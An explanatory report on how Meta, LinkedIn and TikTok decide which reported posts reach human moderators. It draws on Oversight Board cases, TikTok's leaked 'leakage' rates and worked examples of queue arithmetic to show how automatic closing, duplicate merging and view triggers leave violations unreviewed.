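The Board had also suggested that Meta use past overturn rates to decide what to do with a post while it awaits review. For example, if reviewers nearly always confirm one type of violation, Meta could act on such posts sooner. Meta agreed to study the rates but refused to base decisions on them, because this could create an assumption of guilt before the review. That is a serious concern if the rates differ by language or region, since Meta would be penalizing users for other people's violations. But leaving every post up assumes that none of them break the rules, which was wrong for most posts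 when the overturn rate was 30%.

In October 2023, the Oversight Board published a quarterly report whose title credited its recommendations with "key changes" to cross-check. Meta kept the list-based part of cross-check and renamed it Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024. Meta's page of responses, last updated in October 2024, still listed ending the backlog as a commitment and gave no new waiting times.

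### The Urdu newspaper and HIPO

After Meta removes a post, HIPO can queue it for another review, but the review happens only if reviewers have time. The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) describes a post that waited in this queue but never got that review.

In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook a link to one of its articles. The post reported a Taliban spokesman's announcement that schools and colleges for women and girls in Afghanistan would reopen in March. On 20 January, a user clicked to report the post but didn't finish the report. The click still triggered a classifier, which flagged a possible violation of the rules on dangerous organizations and sent the post to a reviewer.

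The reviewer, who spoke Urdu, decided that the post praised the Taliban and removed it. Meta also restricted the account of the page administrator who had posted it, blocking new public content for three days and advertising and live video for longer. The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer agreed with the first.

Meta's software then put the post in the HIPO queue. Meta told the Board that nobody reviewed it there because it scored lower than other posts and because of the reviewer capacity allocated to its market. The newspaper also appealed to the Board. Meta concluded that the post was permitted news reporting only after the Board selected the case, and it restored the post on 25 February, after more than a month.

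The first failure was that both reviewers made the same mistake. Facebook's rules allow users to report news about a banned group, but reviewers' internal guidance was to remove anything that "makes people think more positively about" such a group, which could include news of schools reopening. The guidance didn't define reporting, and Meta's policy was to remove posts whose purpose was unclear. The Board found the mistake understandable, but Meta couldn't explain it because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons.

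The appeal was therefore a weak check. A second reviewer is good at catching careless errors, since two people are unlikely to be careless about the same post, but is much less help when both reviewers are following the same unclear instructions.

In a separate failure, the queue ranked the post too low. The Board thought the post should have scored high because the news was of public interest and a newspaper had posted it. The newspaper has the largest circulation of any Urdu newspaper in India and claims more than a million readers a day. Its page had been on the cross-check list before Meta changed the program.

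Meta didn't disclose the post's score on each factor, but two of them may have lowered its priority for review. The post had only about 300 views. If the software predicts reach from a post's own views, as Meta's published popularity model does, then removing a post quickly also lowers its priority. The estimated probability of a mistake may also have been low because two reviewers had agreed. If so, HIPO is worst at finding errors caused by unclear guidance, since reviewers make those errors consistently.

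A higher rank might not have led Meta to restore the post either, because HIPO reviews go to contractors, who might have read the same guidance in the same way. The specialists who review listed accounts' posts have more freedom to consider context, and the Board thought Meta probably wouldn't have removed the post if the newspaper had still been on the list.

The post's low score mattered because HIPO's review capacity was limited. In mid-2022, HIPO had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers, who also worked on other queues. The Board's summary treats this figure as if it described the time of the case, but the post entered the queue in January and Meta had restored it by the end of February. The number of reviewers may have been different then. Meta also didn't say how much of their time went to HIPO, so the figure doesn't show how many posts they could check.

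The Board asked Meta to review HIPO's ranking, especially for news reporting, and to increase its capacity in all languages. Meta classed both requests as "assessing feasibility". Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, last updated in June 2023, describes experiments in Urdu and at least eight other languages that seemed to make HIPO more accurate. Meta also planned to pool reviewers across its systems for preventing mistakes, and expected this to increase HIPO's capacity considerably. Pooling helps if some Urdu reviewers are idle while HIPO has a backlog, but if they are all busy, each extra HIPO review means one fewer review in another system.

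## Reported posts that no person reviewed

Two reviewers wrongly decided that the Urdu newspaper's post broke the rules. The Oversight Board has also ruled on posts that Meta wrongly left up after users reported them, often without anyone reviewing the reports. Meta's answers to the Board in these cases explain part of what its software does with low-ranking reports.

### Twelve reports about one post

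In April 2023, a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colors of the transgender flag, with text about "curtains that hang themselves" and "spring cleaning". The user's profile included the words "I am a transphobe". In January 2024, the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* found that the post broke Meta's rules on hate speech and suicide by encouraging transgender people to kill themselves.

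Eleven users reported the post 12 times in April and May, but no person reviewed a report or appeal about hate speech. Software closed ten of the reports and sent the other two, which cited the suicide rules, to reviewers, who both found no violation. Three users then appealed. A reviewer rejected the one appeal that cited the suicide rules, and software closed the two that cited hate speech.

Meta told the Board that the first hate speech report had low scores for severity and virality. The low virality score is plausible, since the post got fewer than 50 reactions. The low severity score is harder to understand, because reports of the same post under the suicide rules ranked high enough for review. The reason users chose for their reports seems to have made the difference, as it did with the Christchurch video.

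Meta's software closed the later hate speech reports as duplicates, which Meta said it does to make decisions consistent. The Board accepted this as reasonable on a large platform, but noted that it makes the first decision more important, because that decision also settles the reports that follow. No reviewer had considered the first hate speech report here. The software had closed it for its low score and then closed the others because of that decision, although each new report was some evidence that the score was too low.

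Human review also failed. According to Meta, reviewers have the training and tools to act on violations outside the queue they are working on, so any of the three who saw the post could have removed it as hate speech. But Meta's guidance treated an attack on a flag as an attack on a concept, not on people, and Meta told the Board that leaving the post up followed from "a strict application" of this guidance. Reviewers might have made the same mistake with the other ten reports if software had sent them for review. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case. It disabled the user's account in August 2023 after finding several other violations.

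The Board suggested that the severity score could include the statement in the user's profile. That information seems more useful for estimating the violation probability, because it makes an ambiguous joke more likely to be an attack but doesn't make the attack more harmful.

### Closing a report after 48 hours

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (July 2024) describes a case in which an Instagram account that shared AI-generated images of Indian women posted a nude image resembling a public figure. A user reported the image as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. The user appealed, and software closed the appeal too. Meta removed the image after the Board selected the case.

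Meta told the Board that its software can close a report and leave the post up if nobody reviews the report within 48 hours, unless the report is about child sexual abuse or the software detects a high likelihood of a violation. But in the General Secondary Review part of cross-check, Meta removes a post if nobody reviews it in time.

Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each day and reviewers can handle 600. Without a time limit, the backlog grows by 400 a day and reaches 12,000 after 30 days. With a limit of 48 hours, it levels off at about 800, and the software closes 400 reports a day without review. Reviewers handle 600 a day either way, but the time limit removes the chance that they will reach a low-ranked report on a quiet day the following week. An appeal that gets the same score as the original report will rank just as low and may expire in the same way.

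Except in cases of child abuse, the rule depends on how likely a violation is, not how severe it would be. Post B in the first section had a 30% chance of being a very serious violation. Its severity could move it up the queue, but if reviewers still didn't reach it within 48 hours, the software could probably close the report, since 30% is unlikely to count as a high likelihood.

The Board considered whether intimate images should be exempt from automatic closing, because they can do great damage even in 48 hours. It made no recommendation about automatic closing in general, saying it didn't have enough information about how Meta uses the practice across its policies.

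The software may have scored the Indian image low because the user reported it under the wrong rule. Meta later found that the image didn't break its rules on nudity, since it wasn't a close-up as Meta defines one. It broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which Meta listed under bullying and harassment. The RATI Foundation, an Indian group that helps victims get such images removed, told the Board it had never heard of this rule. If the software checks an image mainly against the rule the user selects, it can correctly find no pornography but miss a violation of another rule. The Board didn't explain in its decision how the software scored the image. It asked Meta to move the rule to its policy on sexual exploitation, where users would be more likely to look for it.

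It is unclear to what extent the pandemic led Meta to start closing reports automatically. In comments on the Polish case, EFF, a digital rights group, wrote that Meta's systems often fail to prioritize posts for human review and that this got worse when Meta reduced the number of moderators during the pandemic. This fits Facebook's warning in May 2020 that it would handle far fewer appeals. But EFF's comment doesn't show that Meta introduced automatic closing because of the staff shortage, and a shortage in 2020 can't explain why the 48-hour rule still applied in 2024. Meta's statement to the Board gives the conditions for closing a report but no justification. The most likely reason is that Meta still receives more reports than its reviewers can handle.

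### Copies of an earlier decision

The same decision covers an AI-generated nude image of an American public figure. Meta's specialists had already removed an identical image and added it to a bank, a collection of known images that software compares with users' posts. The software therefore removed the new copy automatically. It also closed the appeal of the user who posted it. The Board agreed with the removal.

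Meta hadn't added the Indian image to a bank, even after removing it. The company said it had relied on news coverage as a sign that the American image was spreading, and the Indian one had received no such coverage. It added the Indian image after the Board asked about this. The Board pointed out that private individuals rarely get news coverage, so they may have to find and report every copy themselves.

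Meta also argued that banks can cause too many removals, which has happened on its own platform. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer wrongly added to a bank. Software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded, but Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board.

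### The British riots

In some cases, the software doesn't just close a report but decides that the post is permitted. This happened during the riots in Britain between 30 July and 7 August 2024, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false rumors that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. The Oversight Board's *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), published on 23 April 2025, examines three Facebook posts from that time:

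- A text post of 31 July called on people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. It had more than 1,000 views.
- A post of 4 August showed a giant white man chasing Muslim men, with a time and place for a gathering in Newcastle. It had fewer than 1,000 views.
- Another post of 31 July showed four Muslim men, one holding a knife, chasing a crying toddler outside Parliament. It had more than 1,000 views.

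Both images were probably AI-generated. Users reported all three posts, but Meta's software found no violations, and when the users appealed, software confirmed the decisions. According to Meta's *Posts Supporting UK Riots Bundle* (2024), no person reviewed the posts until the Board selected the cases. The Board announced the selection on 3 December, almost four months after the riots ended.

Meta may mean that its software cleared the posts, or only that their scores were too low to justify a review. In either case, the reports apparently never entered a review queue, so more reviewers that week might not have helped. The text post is the clearest failure because it called for violence in plain English while similar attacks were in the news.

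Like a suicide threat, an invitation to a riot can be dangerous even if few people see it. The Board added that during such disorder, even posts by people with little influence could go viral and do great harm.

Meta has special measures for crises, but it didn't designate Britain a high-risk location until 6 August, the day before the riots ended. The Board recommended criteria that would trigger them immediately. It also asked that Meta's in-house reviewers assess posts that could lead to imminent violence, then advise the larger workforce on how to judge similar ones.

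### A popular video that nobody reviewed

The Polish and British posts had small audiences, which helps explain why they ranked low. The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerns a Facebook video with more than 600,000 views. In the video, posted in September 2024, an AI imitation of the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted an online game and claimed players could earn more than a teacher or bus driver. The download link led to a different game.

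Users reported the video more than 50 times. The user who went to the Board had reported it as a scam and then appealed to Meta, but neither the report nor the appeal got enough priority for human review. Meta removed the video after the Board identified the case, which it announced in February 2025, according to Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025).

The Board doesn't give the video's scores, so we can only guess why it ranked low. Meta may consider scams less severe than other violations, or its classifiers may have missed this one. Most of the 600,000 views may also have come before the report, in which case a ranking based on predicted future views would have given the video little priority.

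Even if the video had ranked high enough for a person to review it, it might have stayed up. Only Meta's specialized teams could remove posts for impersonating a famous person to defraud people. Meta wanted to be sure that the celebrity hadn't really endorsed the product, and it feared that ordinary reviewers would apply the rule inconsistently across regions. An ordinary reviewer would have had to refer the video to specialists or find another reason to remove it, such as the misleading link, which broke Meta's rules on spam.

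The Board thought Meta was probably leaving up many scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements, although celebrities often have other protection, such as cross-check. It recommended that Meta let ordinary reviewers enforce the rule and give them signs to look for. In the Ronaldo video, for example, the sound didn't match the lip movements.

Meta also missed a more reliable warning than the user reports. The video had run as an ad, which Meta disabled for breaking its advertising rules. This didn't trigger a review of the original post, so the video stayed up without the paid promotion. The Board suggested that Meta review the original post whenever it finds a violation in the ad. This would probably be a good use of reviewers' time, since Meta would already have evidence against each post.

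### Later cases

The Oversight Board dealt with a similar failure of prioritization on 23 June 2026. In September 2025, an Instagram user had posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-generated, of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. The next day, a Meta system that looks for potentially harmful posts likely to go viral flagged the video, but it wasn't prioritized for human review. Two users reported it a few days later, and one of them appealed, but neither the reports nor the appeal led to human review.

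Meta's experts reviewed the video only after the Board raised the case. They found no violation and decided to restrict it to adults (Meta, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, 2026). The Board overturned the decision to leave it up.

This case shows that a post can go unreviewed even after a system that checks for both harm and virality flags it. If reviewers spent their time on worse posts, the queue worked as intended and Meta had too few reviewers. We can't tell whether that happened without knowing which posts they reviewed instead.

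In 2026, the Board also took up a case about a deepfake of a British politician. According to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board will examine deepfake video of a UK politician*, the post got little engagement, and two users' complaints about it never reached human review.

Posts can also get stuck in the separate queue for the outside fact-checkers who rate content for Meta. Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025) describes a manipulated video that entered this queue but was never checked because there were too many similar posts. Meta did show it to fewer people outside the United States. Fact-checkers in the Philippines had already rated comparable videos false.

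In 2025, a user in the Philippines who posed as a news source shared a fake AI-generated video of damage in the Israeli city of Haifa. Several users reported it, but neither Meta nor fact-checkers reviewed it, according to TechSpot. In March 2026, the Oversight Board ruled that the video didn't meet the threshold for removal but should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. A person who reviewed the reports could therefore have helped viewers by labeling the video.

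### Would a review have helped?

These cases might suggest that Meta would have removed the posts if a person had looked at them. The table compares how the software handled each post with what Meta decided after the Board got involved.

| Post | User reports | Views | What happened to the reports | Meta's later decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish curtain | 12 | Not given; under 50 reactions | 10 closed for low scores, as duplicates or for other reasons; 2 reviewed | Violation |
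| Image of Indian public figure | At least 1 | Not given | Closed after 48 hours | Violation |
| British text post | At least 1 | Over 1,000 | Software found no violation | Violation |
| Giant man | At least 1 | Under 1,000 | Software found no violation | No violation |
| Four Muslim men | At least 1 | Over 1,000 | Software found no violation | No violation |
| Ronaldo video | Over 50 | Over 600,000 | Low priority | Violation |

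The case for an earlier review is strongest for the Indian image and the British text post, which Meta recognized as violations once people reviewed them. But those reviews came after the Board had drawn attention to the posts, and an ordinary reviewer with less time might have missed the violations.

Meta's staff agreed with the software about the two British images. They argued that the picture of the giant man contained no threat or clear target, and that the four men in the second picture referred to the person or people whom rumors had falsely blamed for the Southport murders. The Board rejected both arguments. It noted that the second picture showed four men instead of one attacker, a male toddler instead of three girls, and London instead of Southport. It concluded that Meta's guidance was too formulaic and mostly written for text. Moving such images up the queue would achieve little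 until Meta changed the guidance, and a platform that measures only how many reports its reviewers reach would not notice this problem.

### Whether more reports raise a post's rank

In the Polish case, the Board said Meta had missed two warning signs in the user reports: the number of reports and appeals, and that number relative to how far the post had spread. Meta merged the reports, and there is no evidence that the total raised the post's priority. The Ronaldo video received more than 50 reports, but they did not lead to a review.

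That doesn't prove that Meta ignores the number of reports. If many reports usually do move a post up the queue, reviewers will remove most of the heavily reported posts that break the rules. Users will have no reason to take those cases to the Board, so it will mostly hear about the ones that stayed up.

In principle, several independent reports are strong evidence. Suppose each report multiplies the odds of a violation by ten, as in Gocmen and colleagues' simulation, and a post starts with a violation probability of 1%. One report raises the probability to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. By this calculation, reports from 11 users who had each come across the Polish post separately would have left almost no doubt that it was a violation.

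But users often don't report posts independently. If one person asks ten friends to report a post, the 11 reports may provide little more evidence than one, and the probability of a violation should stay near 9%. A program that treats the reports as independent would calculate a probability close to 100% based on one person's opinion.

The number of views matters too. The Ronaldo video had roughly one report for every 12,000 views, and a harmless post with the same audience might also get 50 reports from people who dislike it. Twelve reports are much more unusual for a post with fewer than 50 reactions. To judge reports well, a platform would need to know how many are usual for permitted posts with similar reach.

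The usual argument against counting reports is that people can organize to file false ones, although Meta said it merged reports in the Polish case for consistency. Even if a high count leads only to a human review, false campaigns can waste reviewers' time. In the earlier example of 600 reviews a day, campaigns against 300 harmless posts would use up half of those reviews. Each unnecessary review can also lead to a wrongful removal, as happened to the Urdu newspaper after a single unfinished report.

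These are good reasons to discount reports that look coordinated, but not to ignore every report after the first. Meta could merge all reports of a post into one job and use the number of apparently independent reports to decide how soon a person reviews it. It could also close a report as a duplicate only if a person has reviewed the original.

### How common are these failures?

We can't use the Oversight Board's cases to estimate how often rule-breaking posts stay up because nobody reviews the reports. The Board explains in *New Cases Involve Posts Shared in Support of the UK Riots* that it can't hear every appeal and favors cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. The cases also depend on unusually persistent users. The person who reported the Indian image, for example, appealed to Meta and then to the Board.

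Meta's *H1 2024 Bi-Annual Report on the Oversight Board* counts more than 7.3 million appeal submissions on Facebook and Instagram in the first 28 days of February 2024, or about 260,000 a day. The Board describes what is apparently the same figure as appeals against removals for hate speech alone, while Meta's report doesn't limit it to one policy. Either way, the Board's handful of decisions a year is too small a sample to provide an error rate.

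A random audit of the reports that software closes could show how many involved posts that broke the rules. Meta would need to record whether the software closed each report for its low score, as a duplicate or after 48 hours, because each would call for a different remedy. For instance, if many of the reports closed as duplicates involved violations, Meta should change how it merges reports before hiring more reviewers.

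### The Board's advice and Meta's replies

The Oversight Board comes close to recommending such a check in its September 2024 paper on automation. It calls on platforms to audit the accuracy of the systems that enforce rules and of those that prioritize posts for review, especially for coded language like that in the Polish post. It also asks platforms to test whether these systems work for the people most at risk, and warns against relying on results mainly in English. The Board says outside researchers should get enough data to assess the systems.

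The paper discusses the image of the Indian public figure but doesn't mention that software closed both the report and the appeal. This omission is surprising because the Board had warned only two months earlier that automatic closing could seriously affect human rights. An audit of the ranking alone might miss the problem, because a report can be ranked reasonably and still expire before anyone reviews it.

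The paper also describes an appeal that software rejected. After the war between Israel and Hamas began in October 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the violation probability at which its software removed posts from Israel and Gaza. Software removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital because of a classifier's score, and rejected the user's appeal for the same reason. The Board overturned the removal.

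One of the Board's earlier recommendations did lead to more human reviews. Meta's software had removed a Brazilian post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, although the rules allow such pictures for health education. At the Board's request, Meta improved the software's ability to recognize text and other signs that a picture is about breast cancer. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change contributed to the software sending reviewers 2,500 posts that it would previously have removed. The Board doesn't say how many of these posts the reviewers left up, so it is unclear how many wrongful removals the change prevented.

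Meta has been slower to let outsiders judge its accuracy. In a separate decision, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish internal audits of human reviewers and automated systems in a form that allows comparisons between languages or regions. Meta first offered to share accuracy data with the Board in confidence. It later said it had launched a first version of a new system for measuring accuracy and would share data as the system matured. The Board wrote in *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil*, a 2026 summary decision, that it had still not received the data. In May 2026, Meta was still working on 73 of the Board's recommendations, some from 2023.

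Meta now relies more on user reports and less on its own detection for many types of violation, including hateful conduct, according to a Meta report on the first half of 2025 that the Board quotes. Meta says this change is meant to reduce mistakes, and it may well reduce wrongful removals. But it also makes Meta less likely to find a violation in some other way when software closes a report without a review.

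## How LinkedIn and TikTok order their reviews

LinkedIn and TikTok have described simpler methods than Meta's. LinkedIn puts the content most likely to break its rules at the front of the queue. TikTok uses software to check every video at upload, then adds a further review if users report the video or it becomes popular.

### LinkedIn's scores

LinkedIn used to review doubtful content in order of arrival, with hundreds of thousands of items to check every week, according to Search Engine Journal's *New AI Framework Powers LinkedIn’s Content Moderation*. In a 2023 post on the company's engineering blog, Abhishek Chandak objected that reviewers spent much of their time on permitted content, and that violations had to wait behind any permitted content that arrived first. LinkedIn's help page also describes a filter that runs before human review and tries to block some violations within 300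 milliseconds of their creation.

Under the new system, a set of models scores each item as it enters the queue. LinkedIn built them with XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the results of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The models learn from reviewers' past decisions. LinkedIn tests them on decisions from a different period, which helps show whether they still work when the content people post has changed.

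How often the scores change is less clear. Social Media Today wrote that the models constantly update themselves with the latest examples, but in the passage it quotes, LinkedIn mentions only training on past decisions and testing on another period. The "dynamic content prioritization" in the title of Chandak's post may mean only that a new item with a high score moves ahead of older ones. Rescoring matters less for LinkedIn than for Meta, because a post's violation probability stays the same until there is new evidence, such as another user report, while its views can change by the minute.

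The software also decides about 10% of queued items by itself, at what LinkedIn calls "extremely high precision". Precision is the share of the software's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of all true cases that it finds. LinkedIn chooses the model with the highest recall at its required precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the required precision is 98% and a test contains 1,000 violations. If one model finds 300 of them at that precision and another finds 400, LinkedIn would pick the second, even if the first were better at sorting the more doubtful posts left for reviewers.

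LinkedIn said this precision is better than a typical human reviewer's. The comparison favors the software because its precision is measured only on the items it classifies with the most confidence, while a reviewer's average includes difficult ones. Reviewers might do as well on the same easy items. Neither Search Engine Journal nor Social Media Today gives the precision as a number or says whether the automatic decisions are removals, clearances or both.

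### Catching violations 60% faster

LinkedIn reported that the system cut the average time to catch a violation by about 60%. Better ordering could plausibly do this without any extra reviewers. Suppose 100 items are waiting, 20 of them are violations, and reviewers check one item a minute. If they work in order of arrival, they find violations after about 50 minutes on average. A perfect ranking would put all 20 violations first and reduce the average to about 10 minutes. A 60% reduction means an average of 20 minutes, which a fairly good ranking could achieve.

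However, the automatic decisions may account for much of the gain. If the software immediately removes 10 of the 20 violations in this example, half of them don't wait. The average wait would fall by at least 50% even if reviewers still took everything else in order of arrival.

The average also leaves out violations that nobody catches, and it counts a spam comment with three readers the same as a scam with 30,000. If the new ranking delayed the review of a few very popular posts, LinkedIn could therefore meet this target while users saw more harmful content than before.

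### Ranking by probability alone

Still, ranking by violation probability has advantages. LinkedIn can check the estimate against its reviewers' decisions, and it doesn't have to predict views or decide how many spam posts are as bad as one threat. If all the waiting posts would do about the same harm and take equally long to review, this order prevents the most harm. LinkedIn may be closer to that situation than most platforms. The system covers feed posts and comments, and Social Media Today said LinkedIn is less likely than other apps to have incendiary posts.

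This ranking performs worse as posts differ more in severity and reach. Gocmen and colleagues left the probability rule out when they calculated reviewer hours for YouTube videos, because the rules that count views were better benchmarks.

The ranking LinkedIn describes doesn't prioritize posts by severity or ambiguity, although LinkedIn said that automation lets its reviewers concentrate on content that needs them because of "severity and ambiguity". A post with a score of 0.5 is as ambiguous as a post can be, but it waits behind every post with a score of 0.8, and a serious threat gets no priority over spam with the same score. Automation may still help reviewers reach these posts sooner by shortening the queue.

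The new order could also worsen the problem of selective labels. LinkedIn trains its models on a representative sample of reviewers' decisions from the queue, but if reviewers now rarely reach items with low scores, the sample will contain few of them. Testing on a different period won't reveal this gap, because the labels from that period have it too. Reviewing a random sample of low-scoring items would help fill it.

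### TikTok's view trigger

TikTok's Community Guidelines say that every post first goes through automated review. If the software finds a possible violation, it either removes the post or flags it for a moderator. Posts that pass get additional review only if they gain popularity or someone reports them. TikTok's help page says that after a review, moderators can remove a video or keep it out of the For You feed, the app's main stream of recommendations.

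Since 2021, TikTok's software has been able to remove some videos in the United States and Canada without a moderator. Kastrenakes reported in *TikTok will start automating video removals for nudity and more* that TikTok chose categories in which its systems could do this about as well as people.

In an older, Australian edition of its *content moderation* page, TikTok explains the popularity rule by saying that harmful content can spread rapidly. The guidelines don't give the number of views that counts as popular. Andrew Kaung, a former TikTok employee, has said that the threshold was 10,000 views at one point, and that he feared younger users were being exposed to harmful videos before anyone checked them.

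The rule has two advantages over LinkedIn's ranking. TikTok doesn't need to forecast views, because it waits until people have watched the video. A video can also reach a moderator even if the software didn't flag it. On LinkedIn, a popular post that the models wrongly classify as harmless goes to the back of the queue or never enters it.

The two methods can choose completely different posts. Take the four invented posts from the first section, and suppose that software has flagged none of them for TikTok's moderators, nobody has reported them, and they have no views yet. With a trigger of 10,000 views, TikTok's moderators see only C, the popular post that is probably harmless. With two reviews available, LinkedIn's method picks A and D, the most likely violations. Neither method picks B, the most serious suspected violation. TikTok's trigger leaves 7,300 units of expected harm after one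 review, while LinkedIn's ranking leaves 26,500 after two.

### When harm doesn't depend on views

A platform that waits to review a video until it reaches a set number of views accepts whatever harm the video does before then. How much harm that is depends on whether harm grows with the audience.

Suppose the software misses 100 violating videos and nobody reports them. Ninety-nine get 1,000 views each and one gets a million. Suppose also that TikTok immediately and correctly reviews any video that reaches 10,000 views.

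| How the harm arises | Total harm without human review | Total harm with the trigger | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each view does 1 unit | 1,099,000 | 109,000 | 90% |
| Each video does 1 unit once anyone has seen it | 100 | 100 | None |

In the first case, a single removal prevents nine-tenths of the harm, so it is a good use of a moderator's time. The trigger works even better when harm grows faster than the audience, as it might with a dangerous stunt that viewers copy and film. In the second case, the trigger achieves nothing, because a video that persuades one child to contact a predator has done its damage long before it becomes popular, and most such videos never become popular.

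Self-harm videos are somewhere in between. More views reach more vulnerable people, but the harm to each person may depend on how many such videos that person watches. A trigger based on each video's views can't detect this. A teenager could watch 50 self-harm videos with 2,000 views each without any of them reaching a trigger of 10,000. TikTok's recommendations make this a realistic concern. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes an internal test in which an employee followed several accounts with sad or painful content and, after 20 minutes, ended up in what the employee called a "negative" filter bubble.

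User reports are supposed to catch harmful videos whose audiences are too small to trigger further review, but they are unreliable for some subjects. ZenML, a software company, notes in its summary of Pinterest's experience that users underreport self-harm content and that people who look for harmful content won't report it. Self-harm videos with small audiences can therefore escape both of TikTok's routes to further review.

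A fixed number of views also represents a larger share of speakers in a smaller language. A video with 10,000 views may have reached a noticeable share of all Estonian speakers, but only a tiny share of English speakers. TikTok could set lower triggers for smaller languages, but its guidelines don't mention any.

### The Kentucky documents

Some of TikTok's internal figures became public by accident. In October 2024, Kentucky and other states sued the company, alleging that it had deceived the public about risks to children. Kentucky blacked out about 30 pages of its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. A judge then sealed the complaint. NPR reviewed the hidden passages before publishing the report by Allyn and colleagues.

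The complaint includes what TikTok called "leakage" rates. *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, defines leakage as content that breaks TikTok's rules but that TikTok doesn't remove or moderate. The first two columns give the rates Allyn and colleagues published. The last column gives the smallest sample that could produce each rate.

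| TikTok's name for the violation | Leakage rate | Smallest sample that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of pedophilia | 35.71% | 5 of 14 |
| Minor sexual solicitation | 33.33% | 1 of 3 |
| Minor physical abuse | 39.13% | 9 of 23 |
| Leading minors off platform | 30.36% | 17 of 56 |
| Glorification of minor sexual assault | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Fetishizing minors | 100% | 1 of 1 |

The reports don't give the sample sizes. Multiples of these numbers would fit too, such as 10 of 28. But if TikTok had checked thousands of videos for each violation, all six rates would be unlikely to match such small fractions. At least some of the rates probably come from a few dozen videos or fewer, which makes them very imprecise. If TikTok missed 5 of 14 randomly chosen videos, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

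Leakage also differs from prevalence. It is the share of violations that TikTok misses, so it can be high even when violations are extremely rare. The published rates don't include the number of videos or their views. They also don't show whether the missed videos stayed below the view trigger or moderators saw them and left them up. Still, a view trigger offers little protection against several of these violations. For example, an adult trying to lead a minor off the platform needs to reach only one child.

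The documents give a different explanation for why some self-harm videos had more than 75,000 views before TikTok identified and removed them. According to Allyn and colleagues, TikTok's own studies found that some suicide and self-harm content had escaped the first rounds of human moderation. If the trigger was 10,000 views at the time, these videos should have reached a moderator long before they had 75,000. A lower trigger would have sent them to a moderator sooner, but they might still have been left up. According to the documents, the later rounds of review often didn't take account of certain types of content or rules for particular ages.

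The complaint also alleges that TikTok let some popular creators whom it considered "high value" post content that broke its rules. If that is true, TikTok was most likely to leave up after review some of the same videos it was most likely to review.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". This is a fair warning, since Kentucky selected the documents and had every reason to include the worst rates and leave out policies that TikTok enforced well. The press reports also don't date the leakage study. But Haurek didn't dispute the rates or offer newer ones in his statement. The safeguards he listed, such as screen-time limits and private accounts for users under 16, don't help TikTok find the violations it misses. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Complaint Against TikTok Inc* (2024) had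 already alleged in June that TikTok knew its automated and human moderation failed to remove violating content as promised.

### What TikTok's public figures leave out

TikTok's public reports make its moderation look far more effective than the leakage rates do. According to its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025), over 99% of the violating content that TikTok removed came down before anyone reported it, and more than 90% before anyone viewed it. These percentages and the leakage rates can both be correct, because the percentages leave out the violating content that TikTok missed. Suppose TikTok misses 360 of 1,000 violating videos and removes the rest. If it removes 634 of those 640 before anyone reports them, it can claim a rate of 99%.

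ABC News quotes an internal TikTok message that calls the company's moderation metrics "largely misleading" because they "do not account for the content that we miss". Facebook's old figure for the share of removed hate speech that its software found first had the same weakness.

The view trigger also doesn't find wrongful removals. If software mistakenly removes a video at upload, the video never gets the views that would bring it to a moderator, so its creator has to appeal. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* describes a European transparency report covering 112 million removals. Software acted on 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed that 97.6% of those decisions were accurate. If both percentages apply to all 112 million removals, about 2.5 million automatic ones were wrong.

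For the second half of 2024, TikTok had reported 99.1% accuracy for its automated moderation, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*. The error rate therefore rose from 0.9% to 2.4%. The later report was the first to include comments, so the software didn't necessarily get worse. Former moderators say that it makes basic mistakes. One described it mistaking fingers in the shape of a gun for a real gun, and marks on a wall for blood (Moise, 2026, *Moderarea postărilor pe TikTok se schimbă radical*).

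### Fewer moderators

TikTok has been reducing its moderation staff. It had 5,807 moderators in the EU in December 2024, down from the 6,354 in its previous report. In July 2026 it cut about 300 jobs in Dublin, part of a second year of cuts to trust and safety teams (Lo, 2026, *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*). The next month it announced about 250 job losses in the United States and the closure of its Nashville office, where some of its moderators worked (92Q, *TikTok Layoffs Raise AI Moderation Concerns*).

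TikTok did not blame the July cuts on AI, and Moise reports that it plans to create hundreds of specialist jobs in Dublin. But if the cuts leave TikTok with less review capacity, it could cope by raising the view trigger. Suppose that doubling the trigger halves the number of videos that reach it. A team half the size could then keep up if TikTok raised the trigger from 10,000 views to 20,000, but a violation that the software missed and nobody reported could get twice as many views before a moderator saw it. Because TikTok doesn't publish the trigger, users wouldn't know about the change.

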